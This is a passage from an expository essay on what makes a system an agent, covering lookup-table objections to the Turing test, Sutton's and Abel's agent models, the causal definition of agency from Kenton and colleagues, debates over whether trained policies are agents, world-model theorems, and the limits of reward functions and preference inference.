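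Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, states the objection as a physical limit. Shieber calculates that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, holding one bit in every Planck volume (a tiny unit of volume derived from fundamental constants), could cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times older would add little more than half a second. The answers also have to travel from the store to the judge, which limits the store's size and cuts the figure to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber calls a test that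 short "no Turing Test at all".

Block answers the general objection by saying that he is discussing the concept of intelligence. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, even an impossible machine with that capacity would count as intelligent. Similarly, a definition of "alive" that included paper clips would be wrong even in a world without paper clips. He also considers a revised definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without letting the amount of search explode. He replies that this puts a condition on the internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism.

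The two positions are compatible. Shieber shows that no physically possible machine could store the table for an hour's conversation, so an hour of good conversation is strong evidence that something other than a memorised list produced it. But this inference from behaviour to machinery works only because we know what storage physically requires. Block can therefore accept Shieber's reason to trust the test and still maintain that it tests for something inside the machine.

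### The behaviourist reply

Behaviourists in this debate hold that what a system does, or could do, settles whether it is intelligent. Ben-Yami defends a version of this view in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes, so on his account the example supports behaviourism. He adopts Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside a system.

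For that reply to work, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent speaker somewhere. One difference is that the machine's tree has no branches left after an hour. Block had already considered this and pointed out that people have limits too, since no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A behaviourist could say that humans would keep going if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory. But to say this, the behaviourist must separate a person's language ability from memory and motivation, and Block notes that these are claims about a person's internal workings.

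McDermott disputes a different step, the claim that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose researchers write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and converses as she would. If it runs for only an hour, it can pass through only finitely many states. An automatic tool, rather than a team inventing replies, could then unroll the program into a tree with a branch for everything the judge might type. Programmers already use such tools to speed up software by computing some results in advance. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, we have no reason to deny that the unrolled version is too, though it can't run for as long.

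This undermines Block's claim that the intelligence must belong to the programmers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the table. The tool has to work out every reply while it builds the tree, so the reasoning is over before the judge types a word. Similarly, a printed multiplication table gives correct products without multiplying. McDermott would answer that we should judge the whole table, as we would a brain, rather than the simple routine that looks things up in it. The disagreement is then partly about whether it matters when and where the replies were worked out, which a function from inputs to outputs doesn't specify.

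### What an agent has inside

A definition that includes the machinery has to specify which parts. Richard Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looks for the parts that psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share. An agent in this model needs input, output and a goal, which is expressed as a reward from outside the agent. The agent has four internal components.

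Perception turns the stream of observations and actions into a "subjective state", a running summary of what has happened. The reactive policy quickly turns this state into an action. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from the state, and the transition model predicts which state would follow each possible action.

In a learning thermostat, perception might combine the current reading with the last few commands to estimate whether the radiator is hot. If it is, the reactive policy would switch the heater off early. The transition model might predict 21.5 °C in ten minutes if the heater stays on, and the value function would rate that worse than 20 °C. The thermostat could try out commands in the model, compare the results, and use them to improve its reactive policy without overheating the room. Sutton calls this planning. The policy is one of four components, and some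 of the others exist partly to change it.

Sutton describes these four components as the most essential elements but says that a single agent rarely has all of them fully developed. The ordinary thermostat with a margin has a simple kind of perception and a reactive policy, but neither of the other two components. The model works better as a template for designing and comparing agents than as a test of what counts as one. Sutton also lists things it leaves out, including curiosity and exploration. All four components should learn, but he describes learning only for the reactive policy.

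Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, ask for much less. They start with the function λ from histories to actions and note that it ignores every mechanism that might produce the behaviour. They then give an exact definition of the bounded agent that Abel later presented in his journal-club talk. An agent is bounded if a finite set of internal states S, a starting state s₀, an update rule u and a policy π can reproduce its choices:

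sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

λ(· | hₜ) = π(· | sₜ)

The internal state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as its memory and the weights of a neural network. Any value function or process for revising the policy is part of the state and the update rule. Abel and colleagues say that the definition covers every agent built so far that has no source of random bits for updating its state.

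| Part | Sutton | Abel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the past | Yes, produced by perception | Yes, produced by the update rule |
| Rule for choosing actions | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate of future reward | Yes, though often undeveloped | Optional |
| Prediction of what actions will do | Yes, though often undeveloped | Optional |
| Finite number of internal states | Not specified | Yes |
| Source of the reward | The world | Either inside the agent or part of the observation |

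Requiring finitely many states excludes some familiar agents. Consider a slot machine player who always pulls the lever with the higher average payout since the first pull. This player is not bounded, because exact averages need counts that grow without limit. A real computer can only approximate this player. Q-learning has a similar problem. According to Abel and colleagues, it is unclear how an agent with finitely many states could keep shrinking its corrections as the classic convergence guarantee requires.

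Other agents are very small. The player who repeats a lever after a win and switches after a loss needs only two states, one for each lever to pull next. Adding a counter that runs from 1 to 1,000 and never affects a choice would raise the number of states to 2,000 without changing the player's behaviour.

Abel and colleagues define an agent's minimal size as the fewest states that would reproduce its future behaviour in a given environment. For this player, the minimal size is two with or without the counter, as long as both levers sometimes pay nothing. Minimal size therefore depends on how the agent behaves. So does whether it counts as a bounded agent, since the definition requires only that suitable machinery could exist, not that the agent contains it.

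Another of their measures, distortion, does depend on what the agent contains. It is the largest difference in an agent's performance between two visits to the same internal state, where performance can be any summary of future rewards. For example, suppose two players always pull left on a slot machine that pays 1 and 0 in turn. The first player has a single internal state. The second has two, which store the last payout, although the payout never affects what this player does.

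If performance means the next payout, the first player's distortion is 1, because the same state comes before both a win and a loss. The second player's is 0, because each state always comes before the same payout. Abel and colleagues say that an agent's performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's internal state changes. By that standard the second player has converged and the first never will, even though both players pull the same lever every time and win the same amounts.

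## Is a trained policy an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al.), the source of the test that the rewired thermostat failed, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. This implies that in most cases a policy is not an agent once its training has stopped, though engineers usually still call it one. For example, a company that trains a neural network to steer a warehouse robot will often stop the training before it sells the robot, so the customer gets a fixed policy.

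### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

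A mouse that chooses right can succeed by arriving there when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If somebody moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two numbers swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays put and the ice changes so that p = 0.25, because a mouse that chooses left will then usually slide right. If both changes happen, right is best again.

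Kenton and colleagues use the term "object-level variables" for the events of a single run, here the mouse's choice, position and utility. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it responds to its causes. The mechanisms are p for the position, q for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. The mouse counts as an agent if changes to p and q lead it to change that rule.

We can separate the two kinds of variable in an experiment by letting the mouse play many times and learn only from earlier runs. An object-level intervention changes one run after the mouse's behaviour has settled, so the mouse has no chance to adjust. For instance, the experimenter might lift it into the left square once. A mechanism intervention changes p or q in every run, so the mouse has time to learn of the change. The experimenter then works out the new decision rule from what the mouse does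 over many runs.

The procedure also checks why the rule changed. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square regardless of which direction it chooses. A mouse that chose its direction to get the cheese should now stop responding to changes in q, because its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Next, suppose the mouse's choice affects its position as before, but its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese.

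A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues use this example to argue against definitions based only on what a system actually does, since under those definitions a lucky fit can count as the pursuit of a goal.

The proof that the procedure finds the right agents needs strong assumptions. Agents must maximise expected utility after every intervention and never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and the experimenter must be able to set each mechanism at will. Real mice are not that consistent, so the procedure is more useful for clarifying what would count as evidence of agency than as a laboratory experiment.

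The definition also needs a boundary between runs. A learner can be written as one fixed mapping from histories to actions, and under that description the mouse's rule stays the same when the cheese moves. The rule changes only if "rule" means how the mouse acts within a run and the learning happens between runs.

### What does the adapting

The rewired thermostat fails the test on its own, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known that "on" would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. Changing the effects of the actions before training produces a different policy, but changing them afterwards doesn't alter the frozen policy. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

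This is stricter than how some of the same researchers use the word elsewhere. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in a particular direction. A thermostat fits that description regardless of who designed it, because it acts as if it were trying to keep the room warm.

Living things raise the same problem. When you touch a hot stove, a reflex through the spinal cord pulls your hand away. The reflex wouldn't reverse if pulling away began to cause burns, but humans who had evolved in such a world would have a different reflex. Evolution therefore plays the same role for the reflex as the designers do for the thermostat. Much the same is probably true of an ant that fights for its queen. A whole human, however, can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

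Under the formal definition, adaptation counts wherever it occurs in the system that the modeller describes. An agent therefore doesn't have to do its own adapting, though it would be natural to reserve the word for systems that do. If the modeller includes creation processes in the system, almost everything with a designer or an evolutionary history is part of some agent.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a factory that builds a thermometer from a blueprint, which then reads the temperature correctly or incorrectly. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and its readings, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes it the goal. They consider all three descriptions reasonable.

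### The case for saying "policy"

AI safety researcher Alex Turner wants people to stop calling trained policies agents. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), Turner points out that a fixed network and a procedure for sampling its outputs define a mapping from observations to output probabilities. "Policy" names that mapping without suggesting how it works. Turner compares calling it an "agent" to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal", because "agent" suggests planning and goals, and safety researchers still need to find out whether the network has them.

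Turner adds that the habit of calling policies agents isn't based on research. Researchers were already doing it by 1995, long before anyone could study what reinforcement learning does to large networks. So the name isn't evidence that reinforcement learning creates goal-directed systems while other kinds of training don't. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning helps turn a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but regards this as a question for experiments.

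Turner would accept calling a policy "agentic" if it works by planning towards a goal represented inside it. This standard concerns the machinery, and it can conflict with the causal definition. For example, a robot that has a goal and plans each route on a stored map meets Turner's standard. But if it can't revise its assumptions about its own wheels, it will keep making the same plans after somebody crosses the wires so that "left" turns it right, and it fails the causal test.

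Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, replies in a review of the post that Turner has a valid point but takes it too far. Kosoy complains that the post never discusses in detail what an agent is, and offers two definitions. An agent in the algorithmic sense learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. An agent in the black-box sense is anything that effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, so it has to do well in a large variety of environments.

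A reinforcement learning algorithm, with its training included, arguably meets both. It learns about the environment (at least implicitly), forms a plan, which is the policy, and carries it out when the policy runs. The trained policy has a weaker claim, since it can be useless outside the environment it was trained in. Kosoy therefore sees a closer link between reinforcement learning and agency than Turner suggests, and the link is closest when the system keeps learning in use. Whether the policy itself is an agent depends on whether it can do reinforcement learning within its context, which Kosoy calls "far from obvious".

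### Agents by virtue of their history

The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that a frozen policy can be an agent because of how it came about. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state tracks something in the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets it, because some pattern of activity inside it comes to track pandas and causes the label "panda". Butlin doesn't think AlexNet pursues any goal, so he looks for the missing condition in how it learned.

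AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusted its weights after each image to fit the correct label. Its answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, without being told the correct moves. Its moves affected what appeared on the screen next, and a move that scored nothing could be necessary for a high score later.

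DQN used a form of Q-learning, which corrects its estimate Q(s, a) of an action's long-run reward by some fraction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose that in a game, opening a door scores nothing, walking through it scores 10, and staying put scores 1 and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. The first time the system walks through the door, its estimate for walking through rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for opening rises to 2.25. This is more than the 1 point for staying put, so the system will now prefer to open the door because of the reward that follows.

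Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if some of its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to their instrumental value. The frozen version of DQN qualifies, since its moves still result from that kind of learning. Butlin considers requiring that an agent still be able to learn, but prefers to start from actions and define them by their causes.

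Suppose somebody uses supervised learning to train another network to copy DQN's moves. It presses the same buttons at the same moments, but Butlin says it is not an agent, because its own training didn't depend on what the moves led to. Butlin also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, since pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the player faces next. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, use a bandit learner to illustrate how their procedure finds a decision.

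| System | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat without its designers | No | No |
| Learner at a slot machine | Yes | Generally no |
| Game-playing system during reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, increasingly as it learns |
| The same system, frozen | Generally no | Yes |
| Copy trained by supervised learning, then frozen | Generally no | No |

On Butlin's account, if two files of weights are identical bit for bit but one came from reinforcement learning and the other from copying, only the first is an agent. This is awkward because the two would behave identically in every possible test, so knowing that only one is an agent would not help a customer predict what the robot will do. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence even for people, holding that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not, at first, be an agent.

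When nobody can test every situation, though, a policy's training history is useful evidence. If a policy learned from long sequences of its own actions, we have some reason to expect it to act now to gain later reward, even in untested situations. Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs never affected their later inputs during training. That argument doesn't apply to models that developers then train by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

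### Learning with frozen weights

A policy with frozen weights can still adapt after training if it takes a record of its past attempts as input, as the in-context learners described earlier do. Kenton and colleagues reject the frozen policy because they assume it can't adapt. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such systems get better at new tasks as the record grows, and the only plausible explanation is that they do some kind of reinforcement learning while processing it. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) makes a similar argument for language models.

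Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the inside of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of the context and retrieved them when it had to decide. This method matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning.

Some robots are almost like the mouse. *Zeva* (2026) describes a policy that records what the robot saw, what it did and what changed as a result, and uses this record to choose its next actions while the weights stay fixed. If the robot's gripper began to slip, the record would contain evidence of it. *VLRLA* (2026) describes policies trained on ordered records of another algorithm's learning, so they can improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar task.

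If we treat each attempt as one run, a system like this can pass the causal test. The network passes only together with its record, because the same weights would fail if we erased the record after every attempt. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) makes the related point that such adaptation depends on the context or an external memory, and studies how to move the gains into the weights so that the model can keep them without the record.

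However, a system can improve with experience without responding to the consequences of its actions. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model its own earlier attempts at a task, each with its score, and let it try again. In some versions, they replaced the scores with random ones, removed them, or flipped them so that the best attempts had the lowest scores. On two sets of programming problems and a set of simulated science tasks, the model improved almost as much with false scores or no scores as it did with true ones.

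Another experiment changed only the scores attached to the earlier attempts, across 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem. Attempts with true scores led to better results than no context in 147 pairings, but they also beat attempts with random scores and attempts with flipped scores in only 14 of those. Much of the effect of past attempts seems to have come from imitation. Showing one model the past attempts raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16 to 34 per cent, and matches to the lowest-scoring attempt increased more than matches to the highest-scoring one.

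Flipping the scores is similar to moving the cheese, because it reverses which actions the model is told lead to reward. A mouse that kept going right would fail the test. But a model that understands a programming problem has good reason to distrust a score that favours broken programs, so ignoring the score may be sensible. The six models were also small or mid-range, well short of the strongest available in late 2026, and the experiments did not include systems that write themselves lessons from past attempts. Still, the result shows that a rising score is weak evidence of agency in the causal sense. Testing for that kind of agency requires changing what the actions lead to and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

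### What a capable policy must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider policies that receive a goal as well as a history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the loading bay and then the charger, or a choice between sequences. The paper proves that if a policy does nearly as well as possible on all such goals, anyone can estimate how the environment works by giving the policy goals and watching what it does.

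Suppose a robot is pushing a crate on an icy floor, and each push works with probability 0.75. We don't know this probability, so we estimate it by offering the robot a choice. It can press button A and succeed if at most k of the next 20 pushes work, or press button B and succeed if more than k work. A robot that is good at achieving goals will press the button with the better odds. At k = 14 it presses B, because more than 14 pushes will work with probability 0.62. At k = 15 it presses A, because at most 15 will work with probability 0.59. The switch at 15 out of 20 gives us the estimate 0.75.

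A less capable robot might switch at a slightly different point, so the theorem limits the error in the estimate P̂ of a probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the policy's success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for a policy that can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.065 for one that can handle goals of 101 steps. Handling longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the estimates were good on average even for agents that failed completely at some goals.

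The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and reach any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also requires goals with more than one step, because Richens and colleagues show that a policy can control immediate outcomes perfectly and still reveal nothing about those probabilities.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that observe their environment only partially. The extension covers even a world where every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After an informed first move, it can wander at random, because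 nothing penalises delay. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

"Contain" therefore has a limited meaning. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Since the proof relies only on the mapping from histories and goals to actions, it would also apply to an enormous lookup table. The theorem also does not show that a frozen policy passes the causal test. If the ice changes and pushes start to work only a quarter of the time, the policy may keep choosing actions as if pushes still worked three-quarters of the time.

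An earlier theorem, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), does cover such changes. It shows that a system that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without first trying things out, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

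The policy in this theorem receives a description of the change as an input. It can respond correctly even when frozen, so it seems to count as an agent under the causal definition without its training process. The theorem also partly connects Kosoy's two definitions, because doing well in enough different environments requires a learned model but not planning.

The theorem applies only to systems that can cope with changes to any variable that affects the outcome, and only to decisions that don't alter the environment, such as labelling a scan. The mouse's choice moves the mouse, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof could be extended to such cases.

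## Are goals part of the agent?

In the theorems about world models, a goal is an input to the policy. The theorems don't cover who chose the goal or whether it belongs to the agent. Researchers usually locate the goal in a reward signal from the environment, the preferences of a designer, or a standard inside the agent.

### Three places to put a goal

These three can differ even in a thermostat. Suppose a designer wants a family to be comfortable and rewards a learning thermostat for sensor readings close to 20 °C. If someone leaves a lamp beside the sensor, the reading might stay at 20 °C while the room cools to 16 °C. The thermostat would then get the highest possible reward even though the family is cold. A simpler thermostat just stores "20 °C" in memory and compares each reading with it. Anyone who considers goals part of the agent would identify that stored number as the goal.

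*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) separates two of these cases. If a goal is subjective, the agent can calculate the reward from its own observations. If it is objective, the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and sends it the reward as a number. For example, a designer sitting in the cold room could send a low reward whatever the sensor reads.

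Animals have no designer to send them numerical rewards, so Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and colleagues split the environment into an external environment, which supplies sensations and receives actions, and an internal environment, which contains a "critic" that turns sensations into rewards. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a parent's praise, which is only a stimulus until the child's internal environment turns it into a reward. That internal environment is part of the child but not part of the agent.

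This works only if "agent" means the part that makes decisions. Later accounts of the split place the agent's boundary differently. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats the internal environment as part of the agent's decision-making system, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) places the critic inside the agent.

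Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, considers what, if anything, reward corresponds to in animals and people. In reinforcement learning, reward corrects the agent's estimates and is also what the agent tries to maximise. One view, nativism, identifies reward with innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. This fits reward's role in correcting estimates. When a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, the signal raises its estimate of what the sound is worth. But if such signals were also what people tried to maximise, science and love would only be means of getting them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

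On a rival view, reward is achieving things we have come to want for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. This view has trouble explaining where these goals come from. If we learn them, the learning needs a target, which goals were supposed to supply.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to maximise. Signals from the retina are likewise evidence about distance, which is not itself a retinal signal. A signal from the button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and we could disregard it once we knew its source. Reasoning can also change the estimate directly, as when somebody who wants a donut reads "600 calories" and wants it less. The usual learning rules still work if the signal is right on average, but fail if it is consistently wrong,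 for example if basic value depends on healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar.

This proposal puts the goal inside the animal without equating it with any signal. However, de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in regulating motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value correct. In his example, Kurt maximises holiness, and we can explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy. But if nothing could make Kurt's estimates right or wrong, it is unclear what his reward signals are evidence of.

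### When one number is enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write the goal as one number to maximise, whether they place it inside or outside the agent. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

Bowling and colleagues set out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. These preferences must satisfy five axioms.

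| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, at least one is as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
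| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step |

They prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ, between 0 and 1, for each step, such that the better option always has the higher expected utility u, where

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

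Here t is the first step of a history and h is the rest. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that they guarantee a utility for each whole history. A designer could use the change in utility at each step as the reward, but calculating that change might require the entire history. The fifth axiom ensures that the reward can be calculated from the latest step alone. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to goals that a designer holds, so it doesn't settle whether the goal is part of the agent.

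A judge who cares about both justice and mercy may have no view on whether a prison sentence or a pardon would be better. If she thought they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a prison nearer the offender's family, would make her prefer it. But she may still have no view after the improvement. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no reward function can represent them, because a reward function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

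Some ordinary engineering goals violate independence. For example, a courier robot might have to make as many deliveries as possible while using no more than half its battery on average.

| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected battery use |
|---|---|---|
| A: short round | 5 | 50% |
| B: long round | 9 | 70% |
| C: stay at the depot | 0 | 10% |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 2.5 | 30% |
| Toss a coin between B and C | 4.5 | 40% |

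Plan A is better than plan B because B breaks the limit. But both coin tosses respect the limit, and the one that includes B is better because it makes more deliveries. Adding the same chance of staying at the depot to both plans has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising one reward while keeping another within bounds can violate their axioms.

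A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Someone who wants a different lunch each day prefers salad on Tuesday if Monday's lunch was soup, and soup if it was salad. A discount can weaken a preference between two options for Tuesday but can't reverse it. This violation is easy to fix by including Monday's lunch in the description of Tuesday's situation. The same fix doesn't work for the judge, because remembering more won't help her compare justice with mercy.

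Abel and colleagues conclude in their paper on the three dogmas that writing a goal as a reward forces it to obey these axioms, and that anyone who does this should ask whether it is appropriate. Hamidi and Deacon think that completeness fails for living things, because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank on one scale. That seems to show that there is no overall evolutionary ranking of organisms, but an individual grasshopper could still have complete preferences about its own future.

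### Many goals behind one policy

When a suitable reward function exists, it is never the only one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves all preferences between policies unchanged. Two reward functions can stand for the same preferences, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

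Changing an agent's rewards can change its best behaviour or leave it the same. Suppose a runner training for a marathon adds a small reward for each day she beats the previous day's time. Her best plan is then to repeatedly slow down and speed up to keep collecting the reward. If she also adds a matching penalty for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel, and her best plan is the same as before she added either. Someone who saw only her training could not tell whether she was using the extra rewards and penalties.

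Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the ambiguity is much worse if the agent may be irrational. They treat a policy π as the output of a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill and bias. Someone who knows the policy perfectly still doesn't know the planner or the goals, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't know either number.

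Take the thermostat rule "on below 20 °C, off otherwise". Let R be 1 for whichever command the rule gives and 0 for the other command. We can now build three systems that follow the rule. The first chooses the command with the highest value of R. The second has the opposite reward function, −R, and chooses the command with the lowest value. The third has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that returns the thermostat rule whatever the reward. This is what they do at 18 °C:

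| System | Reward for "on" | Reward for "off" | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | on |
| Minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | on |
| Indifferent system | 0 | 0 | on |

At 22 °C the rewards for the two commands swap, and all three systems send "off". The first always earns the most reward it can and the second always earns the least. The third system's planner ignores the reward it is given, so we could pair it with any other reward, such as one for comfort or one for a large gas bill, and it would send the same commands. Watching the systems for longer or in other houses won't help us tell them apart, because they send the same command in every situation.

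Anyone who tried to help an agent could do badly if they were wrong about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the observed policy makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three contrived pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. Each of the three contrived pairs consists of the policy plus a few instructions, which makes them about as simple as a pair can be.

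A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer but don't prove it, since nobody has an exact definition of one.

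Their firmer argument is that reversing both the planner and the reward always gives the same policy, and takes only a couple of extra instructions. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something and pursues it fairly well from one who wants the opposite and is very bad at getting it. We could choose a programming language in which the right planner and reward are short to write, but only if we already knew which pair was right.

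We need assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make random mistakes. This excludes the minimiser and the indifferent system, but it leads us to misread people whose mistakes aren't random. A chess player who falls into the same trap every week would seem to want to lose. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share some normative assumptions.

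Looking at the decision machinery can also help identify an agent's goals. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she wants to win, her algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, it might estimate that chance from Bob's confident behaviour and call if it is below one half. She calls either way, but we could learn which goal she had by reading the algorithm. This assumes that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one, and the quantities in a human brain aren't labelled.

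### Agent or device

Any test for goals needs assumptions like these. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as rational. It calls the system a device in the first case and an agent in the second, and compares how well the two descriptions predict what the system does.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally short. The network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo counts as a clear agent, even when it only reacts to the board, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

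To turn this into a calculation, they compile a set of device descriptions and a set of agent descriptions. M_device is the average probability that the first set assigns to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand, and M_agent is the same for the second set. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

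They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. Their scores imply the following odds.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
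| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

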